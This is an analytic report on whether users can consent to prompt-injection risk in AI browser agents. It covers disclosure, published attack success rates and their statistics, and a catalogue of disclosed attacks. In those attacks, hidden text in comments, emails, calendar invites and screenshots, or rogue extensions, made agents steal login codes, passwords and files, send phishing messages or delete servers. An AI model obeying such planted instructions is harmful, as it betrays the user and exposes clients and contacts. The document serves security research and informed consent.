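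A signed release works differently from a warning. A court quoted in Recreation Law's *primary assumption of the risk* said the issue is the scope of the release, and the signer need not have known of the particular risk that caused the injury. By Stein's count, at least forty-six states allow such waivers. But courts refuse to enforce them when bargaining power is too unequal or public policy forbids it, and often limit them to ordinary negligence. OpenAI moves closer to a release by offering "Elevated Risk" features outside its standard warranties, but withdrawing a warranty is not the same as getting a user to give up negligence claims.

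### What difference does an attacker make?

A surgeon can tell a patient how often wounds become infected because hospitals have counted the infections. That rate remains useful for the next patient because nobody chooses which patients get infected.

The risk of prompt injection depends on what attackers decide to do. They can wait until a product is popular, look for people whose accounts are worth robbing, and rewrite the planted text when the vendor blocks it. The risk therefore has no settled size, which may seem to make it impossible to consent to.

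Volunteers in early drug trials accept risks whose size nobody knows, and on Millum and Bromwich's account their consent is valid as long as the researchers are honest about that uncertainty. Risks can also be predictable even when hostile people cause them. Burglars choose which houses to rob, yet insurers can price burglary because thousands of separate decisions add up to a fairly steady rate.

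But the attacker makes a warning go out of date faster and makes averages less useful to particular people. Everyone using the same agent relies on the same model, so a method that works on one user may suddenly work on many. And the bookkeeper, with a dozen clients' bank details in her inbox, is a better target than the average user, so an average that is accurate for the whole customer base could badly understate her risk.

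A vendor relying on consent therefore can't ask for it only once. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues argue that the usual model of consent as a single event fits agents poorly, because a task may involve many steps, retries and other services. In their example, an agent trying to book a table gives the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a reservation and moves on. If the user then withdraws consent, the first restaurant still has the address.

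Asking at every step doesn't work either, because people stop reading the prompts, as they have with cookie banners. Jenkins and colleagues suggest having the agent ask only when it departs from its expected path, and requiring proof of identity for the most sensitive decisions. They leave open where to set the threshold.

### The burglar at the window

Saying that the bookkeeper "accepted the risk" is also ambiguous, because it could mean three very different things: that she accepted the chance of a hijacking, that she permitted the hijacking itself, or that she gave up any complaint against Anthropic if one happened.

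A user who accepts the warning certainly doesn't permit the hijacking. In an argument about abortion, the philosopher Judith Thomson imagined someone who opens a window to air a stuffy room, knowing that there are burglars about, and a burglar climbs in. It would be absurd to say that he may now stay because she let him in, and even more absurd if she had installed bars and he got in through a defect in them. A user who turns on an agent with safeguards is in much the same position, and whoever planted the malicious text still wrongs her, however many warnings she read.

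Thomson didn't discuss the company that made the bars, which corresponds to the vendor here. If the company had told its customer that a determined burglar could bend the bars, she could hardly complain that it had promised her perfect security. She could still complain if it had known about a weak joint and said nothing, or had skipped a cheap test that would have found it.

The Arkansas court quoted a legal textbook that makes a similar point about pedestrians. A person who walks through fast traffic doesn't consent to drivers being careless. Rather, "he is insisting that they shall" take care. He knows about the danger and relies on drivers to reduce it. A user who has read Anthropic's warning can reasonably take the same attitude. Unless she has agreed to something more, she accepts only the risk that remains after the company has done its job properly.

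A vendor might object that this makes accepting a risk meaningless, since accepting a risk ordinarily means not complaining if things go badly. That objection is fair for losses that nobody could reasonably have prevented, but not for losses that the vendor could have prevented, and a user usually can't tell which kind hers was.

### Email, bank cards and city streets

People take hidden, adversarial risks every day. Anyone with an email account gets messages from criminals who keep changing their tricks. Thieves can steal a card number from a shop's computers without the cardholder noticing, and a mugger chooses the victim and the moment. Hardly anyone could give the odds of these attacks. If people validly accept these risks, it is unclear why they could not also accept the risk of a hijacked agent.

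This is the best argument for the vendors, and it defeats the simplest case against them. A person can consent to a risk even if it is hidden, hostile and of unknown size to them. But people in these cases have more information than the comparison suggests.

People know city streets from long experience. They have friends who have lost a wallet, and they learn which places to avoid at night. Banks count card fraud and police record street crime, so someone knows roughly how large the losses are, even if the cardholder or pedestrian has never looked. Cardholders also have a right to get money back. US federal law limits their liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. They need to understand very little about card fraud, because businesses bear most of the loss and so have a reason to prevent it.

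The bookkeeper has had little time to learn how agents fail. She has no loss figures, and the vendors don't promise in their warnings to cover losses. Nobody can reverse the leak of a client file. Her bank might refund a purchase made by a hijacked agent, but it might also argue that she gave the agent access to her card.

The comparison with email is harder to answer. Stolen messages can't be recovered either, and no email provider promises to compensate for them. People can avoid many email scams by being careful, but care can't protect them from text that only an agent reads. Still, some attacks on email work even when the user makes no mistake, and people started using email long before it was familiar.

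Many people may never have consented to the risks of email in any serious sense. They put up with the risks because they can't hold a job or deal with a bank without an email address. If so, comparing browser agents to email doesn't help vendors much. People can still do without a browser agent, and a vendor would want to point to that freedom to show that its users chose the risk.

Vendors control two of the differences. They could publish how many customers attackers harm and promise to cover losses. A user with a reliable promise of compensation would need to know much less about the odds, at least for losses that money can repair.

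### The people who never saw the warning

The bookkeeper's clients never installed the agent, but their invoices, bank details and complaints about late payments are in her inbox, and a hijacked agent can copy them as easily as her own papers. The agent may also send her colleagues and clients messages in her name, like the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration.

Consent changes only the rights of the people who give it, so a user can't accept the risk of prompt injection on her clients' behalf. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent should govern an agent's effects on people who never dealt with it, and suggest that some settings may need group consent or negotiation.

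Requiring everyone's consent would be unreasonable, however. People who send an email know that the recipient may forward it, leave a laptop on a train or choose a weak password. A friend who sends dinner plans has no right to approve the recipient's software. But when the user owes someone confidentiality, as a lawyer or a bookkeeper does, or when the account belongs to an employer, the information isn't hers to risk. A warning can at most remind her to ask the client or the employer first.

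### Tests for a warning

No single test settles the matter, and a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another, as reimbursement does for ignorance of the odds. A vendor that wants to treat acceptance of its warning as consent should be able to show that:

- An ordinary user who has read the warning can describe something specific that a hijacked agent could do in their own accounts, and knows that they might not see it happen.
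- The vendor has disclosed what it knows about the kinds of attack and the losses, and has admitted which figures it doesn't have.
- The user sees the warning before granting access and realises that clicking on means accepting a risk as well as installing software.
- A user who refuses still has a workable way to do the task.
- The vendor tells existing users when the risk changes substantially.
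- The user knows who will bear a loss, and the vendor asks separately for any waiver of claims.
- The warning covers other people's information, and the vendor doesn't treat the user's click as permission from clients, employers or correspondents.

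## Can a user tell how likely a hijacking is?

To work out the odds of a hijacking, a user would need to know how often the agent encounters planted instructions and how often it follows them. Anthropic publishes detailed attack success rates, mostly in system cards, the technical reports it releases with its models. Those rates depend heavily on what Anthropic counted and who was attacking. There is very little public evidence on how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary use.

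### From 23.6 percent to zero

Before Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without the new defences and 11.2 percent with them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a different test, in which an automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and made 100 attempts in each environment. With the latest safeguards, 1.4 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded.

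Most of that improvement came from the safeguards. Opus 4.5 was still hijacked 7.6 percent of the time with the safeguards from the original launch, while the older Sonnet 4 was hijacked only 2.0 percent of the time with the new ones. A user therefore can't tell much about her risk from knowing only which model she is running.

These figures are now out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a browser test with 129 environments and ten attempts in each. The attacks came from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent was certain to see the planted text, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. In September, Anthropic published results from a set of 110 environments in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1.

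Anthropic ran the models once with no safeguards and once in "auto mode", its strongest protection. Auto mode combines probes, which inspect incoming content for planted instructions, with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. The table shows the results for models that reason before they act.

| Model and date of test | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
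|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, July | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5, July | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Fable 5, September | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |
| Fable 5.1, September | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Opus 5, September | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
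| Sonnet 5, September | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The zeros in the July result apply only with auto mode on, though The Decoder's headline suggested that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection. The auto mode columns do show a large advance on 2025, even allowing for the change of test.

The July and September rows aren't directly comparable. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, yet attacks succeeded in 29.7 percent of attempts on Mythos 5 in July and 6.04 percent on Fable 5 in September. In between, Anthropic changed the set of environments and began to count cases in which its software passes a request to another model. A reader who saw only one of these figures couldn't tell how much it depended on the test.

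### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic's safety page for Claude in Chrome lists a rate of less than 0.08 percent. That matches the result for Opus 4.8 in auto mode, where 1 of 1,290 attempts succeeded, or 0.078 percent. Counted by scenario, the same result is 1 in 129, or 0.8 percent, which is ten times as high. Anthropic doesn't explain on the page which way it counted.

Both counts are correct. The attempt rate is the chance that one planted message works, while the scenario rate is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in ten tries. The scenario rate better describes the risk to the freelance bookkeeper from the previous section, because someone who wants her client files can easily send her ten emails. For a shopper whose agent comes across a single malicious review, the attempt rate is a better measure.

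The same model can also look quite different when successes are counted by attempt and by scenario. Without safeguards, fewer than a third of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in nearly two-thirds of scenarios. For its 1.4 percent figure from November 2025, Anthropic gave only the rate per attempt. With 100 attempts per environment, that average could mean that one or two attempts succeeded in nearly every environment, or that attempts almost always succeeded in a couple of environments and never in the rest.

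The number on the safety page is also out of date. Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 by September and released another model on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Later that month, the safety page still gave the number for Opus 4.8.

The reported hijacking rate may not apply to cautious users who approve each action by hand, because it seems to describe the setting in which Claude screens and approves its own actions. Anthropic's browser tests left out the case where the probes run without the rest of auto mode, so there is no published rate for these users. Their risk may be higher or lower than the reported rate.

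### When the attacker keeps trying

The success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. VentureBeat reported an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a desktop interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

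The rise from 17.8 percent after one attempt to 78.6 percent after 200 is much smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent. A single attempt fails with probability 0.822, so eight independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.822^8, or about 21 percent. The attacker would therefore have reached 79 percent after eight attempts, and success would have been practically certain after 200.

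The attempts weren't independent because scenarios differ. If an attack fails on a particular task, a similar attack will probably fail there too. In an extreme case, attacks might always work in 18 scenarios out of 100 and never in the other 82, so the success rate would be 18 percent after both one attempt and 200. Opus 4.6 fell between this case and independent attempts. Its percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in its later desktop tests. If Anthropic also used 14 here, the attacker never succeeded in three scenarios, even without safeguards.

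A user therefore can't calculate from a published single-attempt rate how likely an attacker is to succeed over repeated attempts. The vendor has to run those attempts and publish the result.

Newer models resist repeated attacks much better. In Anthropic's July desktop test, with 200 attempts per scenario and no probes, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7 of 14 scenarios and against Opus 5 in one.

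Anthropic argues that tests like these are harsher than real life, because a criminal doesn't know exactly how the target has set up the agent, and every extra attempt raises the chance of detection. That is reasonable for an attack on one person, but a criminal can also try once on many people. Anthropic itself gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If a million agents read such an email and 0.08 percent obeyed it, the sender would have about 800 hijacked accounts, which could make the attack worthwhile even if the rate looks negligible to each user.

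### What zero in 129 shows

Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios with auto mode on, but a test of that size can easily miss a small risk. If attacks worked in 1 percent of all scenarios, a random sample of 129 would include no successful attacks about 27 percent of the time. If they worked in 2.3 percent, it would include none about 5 percent of the time.

Statisticians use that last figure as a 95 percent upper bound, calculated as 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or about 2.3 percent. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but this test can't rule out any rate below the bound with 95 percent confidence. For September's 110 scenarios, the bound is about 2.7 percent.

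The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that ten attempts in one environment are less informative than ten attempts in different environments. Using all 1,290 attempts instead would therefore probably make the bound too low, at about 0.23 percent.

Even the 2.3 percent figure applies to users only if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of the attacks they will meet. Anthropic picked difficult attacks rather than drawing them from ordinary browsing, and it made sure that the agent saw them, so the rate against amateur attacks on the open web may well be lower.

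The likelihood could also be higher, because the September test reused attacks on newer models that red-teamers had devised against an older one, Claude Opus 4.7. An adaptive attacker would study the current model and its safeguards and change the attack until it worked. Anthropic warns in the same document that public benchmarks built from fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and the warning applies to its own browser test too.

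### The same model against a better attacker

Anthropic's September results for coding agents show how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker. Gray Swan, a security company, runs an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from the test scenarios and makes 200 attempts in each. Against Opus 5 without probes, 2.68 percent of its attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer on a wider variety of attacks, and 90.93 percent of its attempts succeeded on the same 40 scenarios.

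The probes considerably reduced the rate of successful attacks, but not to its earlier level. With probes on, the rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.39 percent with the old attacker to 18.21 percent with the new one, which succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate with probes on, at 12.80 percent.

Anthropic regards the new attacker as a stress test and doesn't expect criminals to have the same advantages, since Gray Swan trained it on the scenarios used to score it. These were also coding tasks, and the table of results doesn't include the full auto mode, so the results don't show that a browser agent will obey nine injections in ten. Still, the measured rate rose more than thirtyfold with the same model and scenarios. Anthropic hasn't published a browser test against an attacker trained in this way, so it is unclear whether the browser results would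 stay at zero.

The user may not know which model is reading the page, either. When Anthropic's classifiers suspect that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking or dangerous biology, the software can pass it to an older model. In the September browser test without safeguards, it did so in about 16 percent of attempts, which included 21 of the 29 successful attacks. By a rough calculation, attacks succeeded in about 12 percent of attempts with a handover and less than 1 percent of those without one.

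Auto mode stopped all 29. The single attack that got through auto mode in September, against Fable 5, also came after a handover to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and reports that all were in low-severity scenarios. It is working on the handover problem. Still, a customer who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection would sometimes have been relying on Opus 4.8.

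### Can users compare vendors?

The best public comparison comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with several AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants in public competitions wrote injections that tried to make leading models leak data, destroy files or send money. Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked across several models for the benchmark. The version in Anthropic's July card had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios.

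After 15 attempts, the attacker had a 2.0 percent chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0 percent chance against GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model. The chance was 30.4 percent against Terra and 43.9 percent against Luna, the other two GPT-5.6 versions. A single attempt on Sol worked 3.1 percent of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

By September, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0 to 4.8 percent, although Anthropic hadn't announced any change to the model. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 percent. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best at 9.2 percent, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 percent.

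Anthropic published this comparison and has a stake in the result, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and the gaps between models are too wide to dismiss. Anthropic also left out models that the competition's participants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the others.

The comparison is less useful to someone choosing a browser agent. Its scenarios cover coding, using software tools and operating a desktop, with no separate category for browsing. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in desktop tasks, which are probably the closest to browsing. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1 percent of the time in those tasks, compared with 0.3 percent in coding and zero in tool use. Gray Swan also tested other companies' models through public developer APIs, which may lack the safeguards in a finished product. The 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore not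 the rate for ChatGPT's browser.

OpenAI, Google and Perplexity appear to have published no equivalent of Anthropic's browser table for their current agents, so their users have only general warnings that safeguards are imperfect. This also gives vendors a reason not to publish, because critics can quote a published number, while competitors that release no results may look safer.

### Turning a success rate into a user's risk

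To estimate how likely a hijacking is, a user needs both the success rate, which is the chance that an agent will obey an injection it has read, and the exposure rate, which is how often the agent encounters one. Because most pages contain no injection, even a perfectly accurate success rate would not be enough on its own.

Call the exposure rate q and the success rate p. The chance that any one page hijacks the agent is q multiplied by p, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − qp. If the agent reads N pages, the user escapes only if none of them hijacks it, which has a probability of (1 − qp)^N. That gives:

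chance of at least one hijacking = 1 − (1 − qp)^N

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent reads 10,000 pages a year, or about 27 a day, counting each email or document as a page, and obeys 0.5 percent of the injections it reads. If one page in 10,000 contains an injection, the agent will read about one injection that year, and her chance of a hijacking will be about 0.5 percent. If one page in 100 contains an injection, the agent will read about 100, and her chance will be about 39 percent.

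All these inputs are illustrative. The table below keeps N at 10,000 and varies the other two. The lowest success rate comes from Anthropic's safety page, and the highest is roughly the stronger coding attacker's rate against Opus 5 with probes.

| Hostile pages | Agent obeys 0.08% of injections | Agent obeys 0.5% | Agent obeys 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.005% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.5% | 16% |
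| 1 in 100 | 8% | 39% | Almost 100% |

For a given number of pages, the risk depends only on the product of q and p, so a user who knows one of them but has no idea of the other knows very little about her risk. At a success rate of 0.5 percent, her yearly risk could range from one in 20,000 to more than one in three, depending on the exposure rate. The number on Anthropic's safety page is also not enough on its own to estimate her risk.

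The formula is also too simple. It assumes that every page is equally likely to be hostile, but attackers concentrate on places and people that might be worth the effort. It also treats each injection as an independent trial. If the bookkeeper's agent meets the same text a hundred times and resists it the first time, it will probably keep resisting, so 39 percent would be too high for her. For the same reason, 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 achieved less than independent trials would have. On the other hand, a new attack that works could hit many customers in the same week. Finally, the result counts every hijacking equally, whether the agent recommends the wrong toaster or forwards a client's bank details.

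### How often do agents meet an injection?

Google described its search for injections on the public web in an April 2026 post called *AI threats in the wild*. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of the English-speaking web with 2 to 3 billion pages in each monthly snapshot. They looked for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and then checked the results by hand.

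The checking was necessary because most of the first matches were harmless, often articles that quoted injections to explain them. Many of the real injections were fairly mild. As a joke, some website owners told visiting agents to change their tone, and others asked for extra context in summaries of their pages. Businesses tried to get AI assistants to recommend them over competitors. One site tried to lure agents to a page that would load text forever.

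The researchers found a small number of injections aimed at stealing data, and several sites with commands to delete all the files on a visitor's machine. These were crude, and many looked like experiments or pranks. The researchers saw no significant use of the advanced theft techniques that security experts had published in 2025. But repeated searches of different monthly snapshots showed a 32 percent rise in malicious detections between November 2025 and February 2026, and the researchers expected attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

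This is reassuring about the open web in early 2026, but it doesn't give a value for q. Google didn't report how many malicious pages it found or what share of the searched pages they made up, so the 32 percent is an increase from an unknown base. The archive also omits most social media and anything behind a login, which excludes much of what a browser agent reads when working in someone's Gmail.

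Even a full count of hostile pages in the archive would not tell a user how likely a hijacking is, because people visit a few sites very often and most sites never. One poisoned comment on a popular forum could put more users at risk than a thousand hostile pages on abandoned blogs. A search for known phrases also misses attacks written in ordinary language, and would probably have missed Hossen's note about office workflow.

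Users and vendors might also disagree about what counts as a hijacking. If hidden text on a seller's page leads an agent to recommend a worse product, the shopper has been manipulated, though she may not call it a hijacking. If q includes that kind of marketing, it could be much higher than the rate of attempted theft.

### What users, vendors and nobody can know

A user can roughly estimate how much her agent reads, and she knows better than the vendor which of her accounts would be disastrous to lose. If she uses Claude, she can look up a success rate for injection attacks. She can't measure how often her agent encounters injections herself, because she doesn't see the hidden text and a failed injection usually leaves no trace she would notice.

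A vendor is in a better position to estimate this. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context in Chrome and flags possible injections, so it could count the flags per million pages and separate webpages from emails and documents. Google's experience suggests that many flags would be false alarms, and the classifier would miss some attacks. But reviewers could check a sample by hand, as Google did, and users could see from even a rough range whether they were nearer the top or the bottom of the table above.

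Vendors can also count the hijackings they confirm through customers' reports and their own investigations. Anthropic publishes neither kind of count on its safety page or in its 2026 browser results. It may have good reasons, such as protecting the privacy of what users read or avoiding numbers that might mislead. Without an explanation, customers can't tell whether the company lacks the figures or has withheld them, the distinction that matters on Millum and Bromwich's account of consent.

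Nobody can yet count the hijackings that both the victim and the vendor missed, or know how often next year's attackers will succeed. The best guide to future risk that a vendor can offer is a dated measurement against the strongest attacker available, with a promise to repeat it. The damage from a hijacking is easier to predict than its likelihood, because limits on what an agent can access still apply when an attack succeeds.

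## What have disclosed attacks shown that the warnings left out?

Researchers have repeatedly hijacked released browser agents in tests, told the vendor, and later published what they did. These disclosed attacks show what a hijacker can reach and how little the user may have to do first, which readers can compare with what the vendor had told its users. They are poor evidence of how often hijackings happen, because the researchers chose the target and wrote the malicious content.

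Some of the disclosed attacks were prompt injections much like the ones vendors had described. Others were also prompt injections, but they started in ways or reached things that the warnings left out. The rest exploited ordinary mistakes in the software around the model, which a warning about prompt injection doesn't cover.

### Attacks the warnings had described

Brave, a browser company that was building its own agent, reported an attack on Comet to Perplexity on July 25, 2025, sixteen days after Comet launched. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a user who opens a Reddit thread and clicks a button to summarise it, not knowing that one of the comments contains hidden instructions. Without any further action from the user, Comet looks up the user's email address, requests a login code for their Perplexity account, reads the code in Gmail, and posts both the address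 and the code in a reply to the comment. The attacker can then take over the account.

Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and shipped a first fix within two days. The next day, Brave found that the fix was incomplete. By August 13 a later fix appeared to work, and Brave published on August 20. Later tests showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

OpenAI's help article on ChatGPT agent describes almost the same attack, including the malicious comment and the code stolen from Gmail. An OpenAI customer who had read it would have known that this kind of attack could happen. Comet's users may not have known, since no warning from Perplexity dating from the launch has been found.

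Brave reported another flaw in Comet on October 1. Comet lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published on October 21, reports that Comet would obey text in the image too faint for a person to notice. The paper's timeline includes no fix. Other vendors had already told users that planted instructions might be invisible, and the advice to users would have been the same for this attack, even though it used an image.

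LayerX, a browser-security company, tried one attack on six products: Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The user visits a malicious page and asks the agent to solve a puzzle there. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, and its last step is to copy login credentials from the user's work account on GitHub, where programmers store code. All six agents copied the credentials, which were in a file LayerX had prepared for the test.

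LayerX sent its report to OpenAI on October 30, 2025, nine days after Atlas launched, and lists the flaw in Atlas as fixed. According to LayerX, Perplexity closed or ignored the report, the three smaller companies never answered, and Anthropic's patch failed. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) covered the results on June 24, about eight months after the earliest report.

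OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned that attackers might steal data from sites where the user was logged in, so their customers had notice of this attack. The attack also depends on a less likely request from the user than the one Brave disclosed. Many people would ask an agent to summarize a Reddit thread, but fewer would tell an agent with access to their employer's code to play a game on an unfamiliar site.

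Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, hijacked Claude in Chrome with an email. In the attack, described in SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the user asks Claude to summarise the latest messages, one of which contains invisible instructions. The attacker could then copy the inbox and share every file in the user's Google Drive with an outside account. Zenity also took over Slack and X accounts by having Claude watch Gmail for the verification codes. "Zero-click" means that the user clicks on nothing malicious, though she still has to ask for the summary.

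Anthropic had described a very similar attack in November 2025, when it published its example of an email with white text that makes the agent leak confidential messages. Zenity reported its findings in December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic classified them as "informative", a label companies typically use for reports they find useful but don't intend to treat as vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that the findings remained unpatched.

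The attack may no longer have worked as well as it had in December. Anthropic's newer models resist injection far better in its own tests, and SecurityWeek gives no success rate. But the label raises the possibility that a warning meant to help users could leave them less protected. If a vendor regards prompt injection as a known limitation that it has already warned about, it may not treat a new working example as a fault that needs its own fix.

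### Attacks that began or ended somewhere unexpected

Most warnings about browser agents concern websites and accounts. In Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the agent, Comet, also reached files on the user's hard disk. The user asked Comet to accept a meeting, and the calendar invitation contained instructions planted far below the ordinary details. Comet then searched folders on the computer, opened a file of passwords and sent the contents to the attacker's website. It showed a warning only after it had sent the data in one version of the attack, and showed none in another version that ran in the background.

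An ordinary browser can display files from the computer, but only when the user opens them, whereas Comet's agent decided when its task required opening them. A user who had logged out of her bank could still have had a list of passwords stolen from her documents folder.

A second attack used the same kind of invitation to get into the password manager 1Password, where the potential loss is far larger than any one account. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, the attacker took the whole vault and locked the user out, provided the 1Password extension was unlocked.

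Zenity reported the file theft on October 22, 2025, and Perplexity rated it critical. Particle News dates the first fix to January 23, 2026. Zenity bypassed that fix, then confirmed on February 13 that a stricter block worked, 114 days after the original report. The Decoder reported that some fixes from Perplexity and 1Password were opt-in, which left the default configuration exposed.

Zenity's write-up also helps to interpret the success rates that vendors publish. The researchers set up one account for the attacker and another for the victim, and revised the invitation until it worked reliably on a wide range of requests. A criminal could do the same on their own accounts, where the real target would never see the failed attempts, and then send the target a single message. Zenity points out that this repeated testing is noisy, so an alert vendor has a good chance of spotting it.

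Brave found that asking the Fellou browser to go to a page was enough for the page's text to take control of it, even if the user didn't ask it to read or summarise anything. Brave reported this on August 20, 2025, and published it two months later without recording a reply or a fix.

Other research suggests that "use trusted sites" is weaker advice than it sounds. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study of seven browsers, four (Atlas in agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet) read the contents of embedded pages from other sites. A user who asks for a summary might therefore be giving the agent a second page that she didn't know was there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner add that a malicious advert can also take data from the trusted page around it. SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack* describes HashJack, a technique that the security company Cato Networks says can use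 any legitimate website to attack an AI browser assistant.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner's data theft on Atlas works only if the sensitive site lets other sites embed it and has a fairly relaxed cookie policy, which rules out many targets. They gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies, and Anthropic hadn't answered by publication. They say OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack, even though Atlas was the only product on which they had stolen the data, and they record no fix.

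Notebookcheck reported that Zenity's attack on Claude also worked in the mode where Claude asks before it acts. Anthropic recommends manual approval to reduce the risk. Notebookcheck doesn't explain whether the user approved a misleading request or never saw one, and better wording could help only in the first case.

It is harder to say whether the warnings covered the two attacks demonstrated on Atlas. The user gives Atlas a routine task, such as signing up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X, and a comment planted under the post sends the agent to a malicious page. In one demonstration, Atlas opened the user's WhatsApp account and sent phishing messages to every contact. In the other, it filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. OpenAI's restrictions stopped Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's AI assistant, Rufus, to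 place the order.

OpenAI's warning about actions that Atlas users "didn't intend" was vague enough to cover both attacks, but few readers would have thought of their friends getting fraudulent messages or of one company's assistant helping another company's agent get around its limits. Zenity reported the attacks to OpenAI in January 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report but had not patched the problem when Zenity published its findings in August, days before Atlas shut down. SecurityWeek explained that there was no easy patch because the attack relied on the browser's purpose of reading pages and acting on them across logged-in sites.

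Zenity's other demonstrations that month did more damage but would mostly threaten programmers. Comet gave the attacker remote control of the computer through AI tools installed on it, Gemini in Chrome deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and Microsoft's agent in Edge corrupted a database. Zenity also planted false entries in the browsing history, and the agents later treated these entries as facts about the user. The entries stay until someone deletes them by hand, so the effects could outlast the attack by months.

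### Ordinary software flaws

On December 26, 2025, a researcher at Koi, a company that monitors browser extensions for businesses, reported a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension, which had more than three million users. If a user visited a malicious page, an attacker could instruct Claude to read her Google Drive, export her conversations with Claude or send emails in her name. She didn't need to ask Claude for anything, and no permission request appeared.

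The flaw, which Koi named ShadowPrompt, came from two programming mistakes. The extension accepted instructions from too many of Anthropic's web addresses, and one of those addresses hosted faulty code from another company, Arkose Labs. The attacker's instructions therefore reached the model as if the user had typed them. Training a model to ignore instructions on web pages doesn't teach it to ignore instructions that appear to come from the user, and Anthropic's attack success rates don't measure this kind of failure.

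Anthropic confirmed the report within a day and fixed the extension on January 15, twenty days after learning of the flaw. Arkose Labs fixed its code on February 19. The Hacker News (2026) reported the flaw in March. Anthropic's advice to stay on trusted sites would have protected someone who followed it strictly. But according to the warnings, the danger comes from content the agent reads while it works, so a user who wasn't using Claude at the time had no reason to think she was at risk.

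Other flaws let a separate browser extension take control of the agent. LayerX reported one of these, known as ClaudeBleed, on April 27, 2026. An extension with no permissions could make Claude copy code from a private GitHub repository, or send the user's last five emails to a stranger and then delete the sent message. Chrome shows no permission warning when people install such an extension, because the extension uses Claude's permissions instead of requesting its own.

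Anthropic replied the next day that it had already found the flaw, according to CyberInsider. Anthropic's update blocked the attack in the extension's standard mode, but LayerX switched Claude to a more powerful mode, with no notice to the user, and the attack worked again. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that researchers got past the fix within a day and that both ClaudeBleed and ShadowPrompt are now closed.

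In July, researchers at Manifold Security found that an extension could fake a user's click to start one of Claude's built-in tasks. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the fake click could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, silently if the user had turned on "Act without asking". Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and closed them as resolved. But the researchers said Anthropic had limited what an extension could request without checking where the requests came from, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*.

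The widest of these attacks appeared in September. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes how Forever Security used one extension to take over the AI features in five products. The extension needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. It could control the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In Chrome's Gemini it couldn't control the agent, but it could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone. Comet was the worst affected, because the extension could also read files and obtain the browsing history there.

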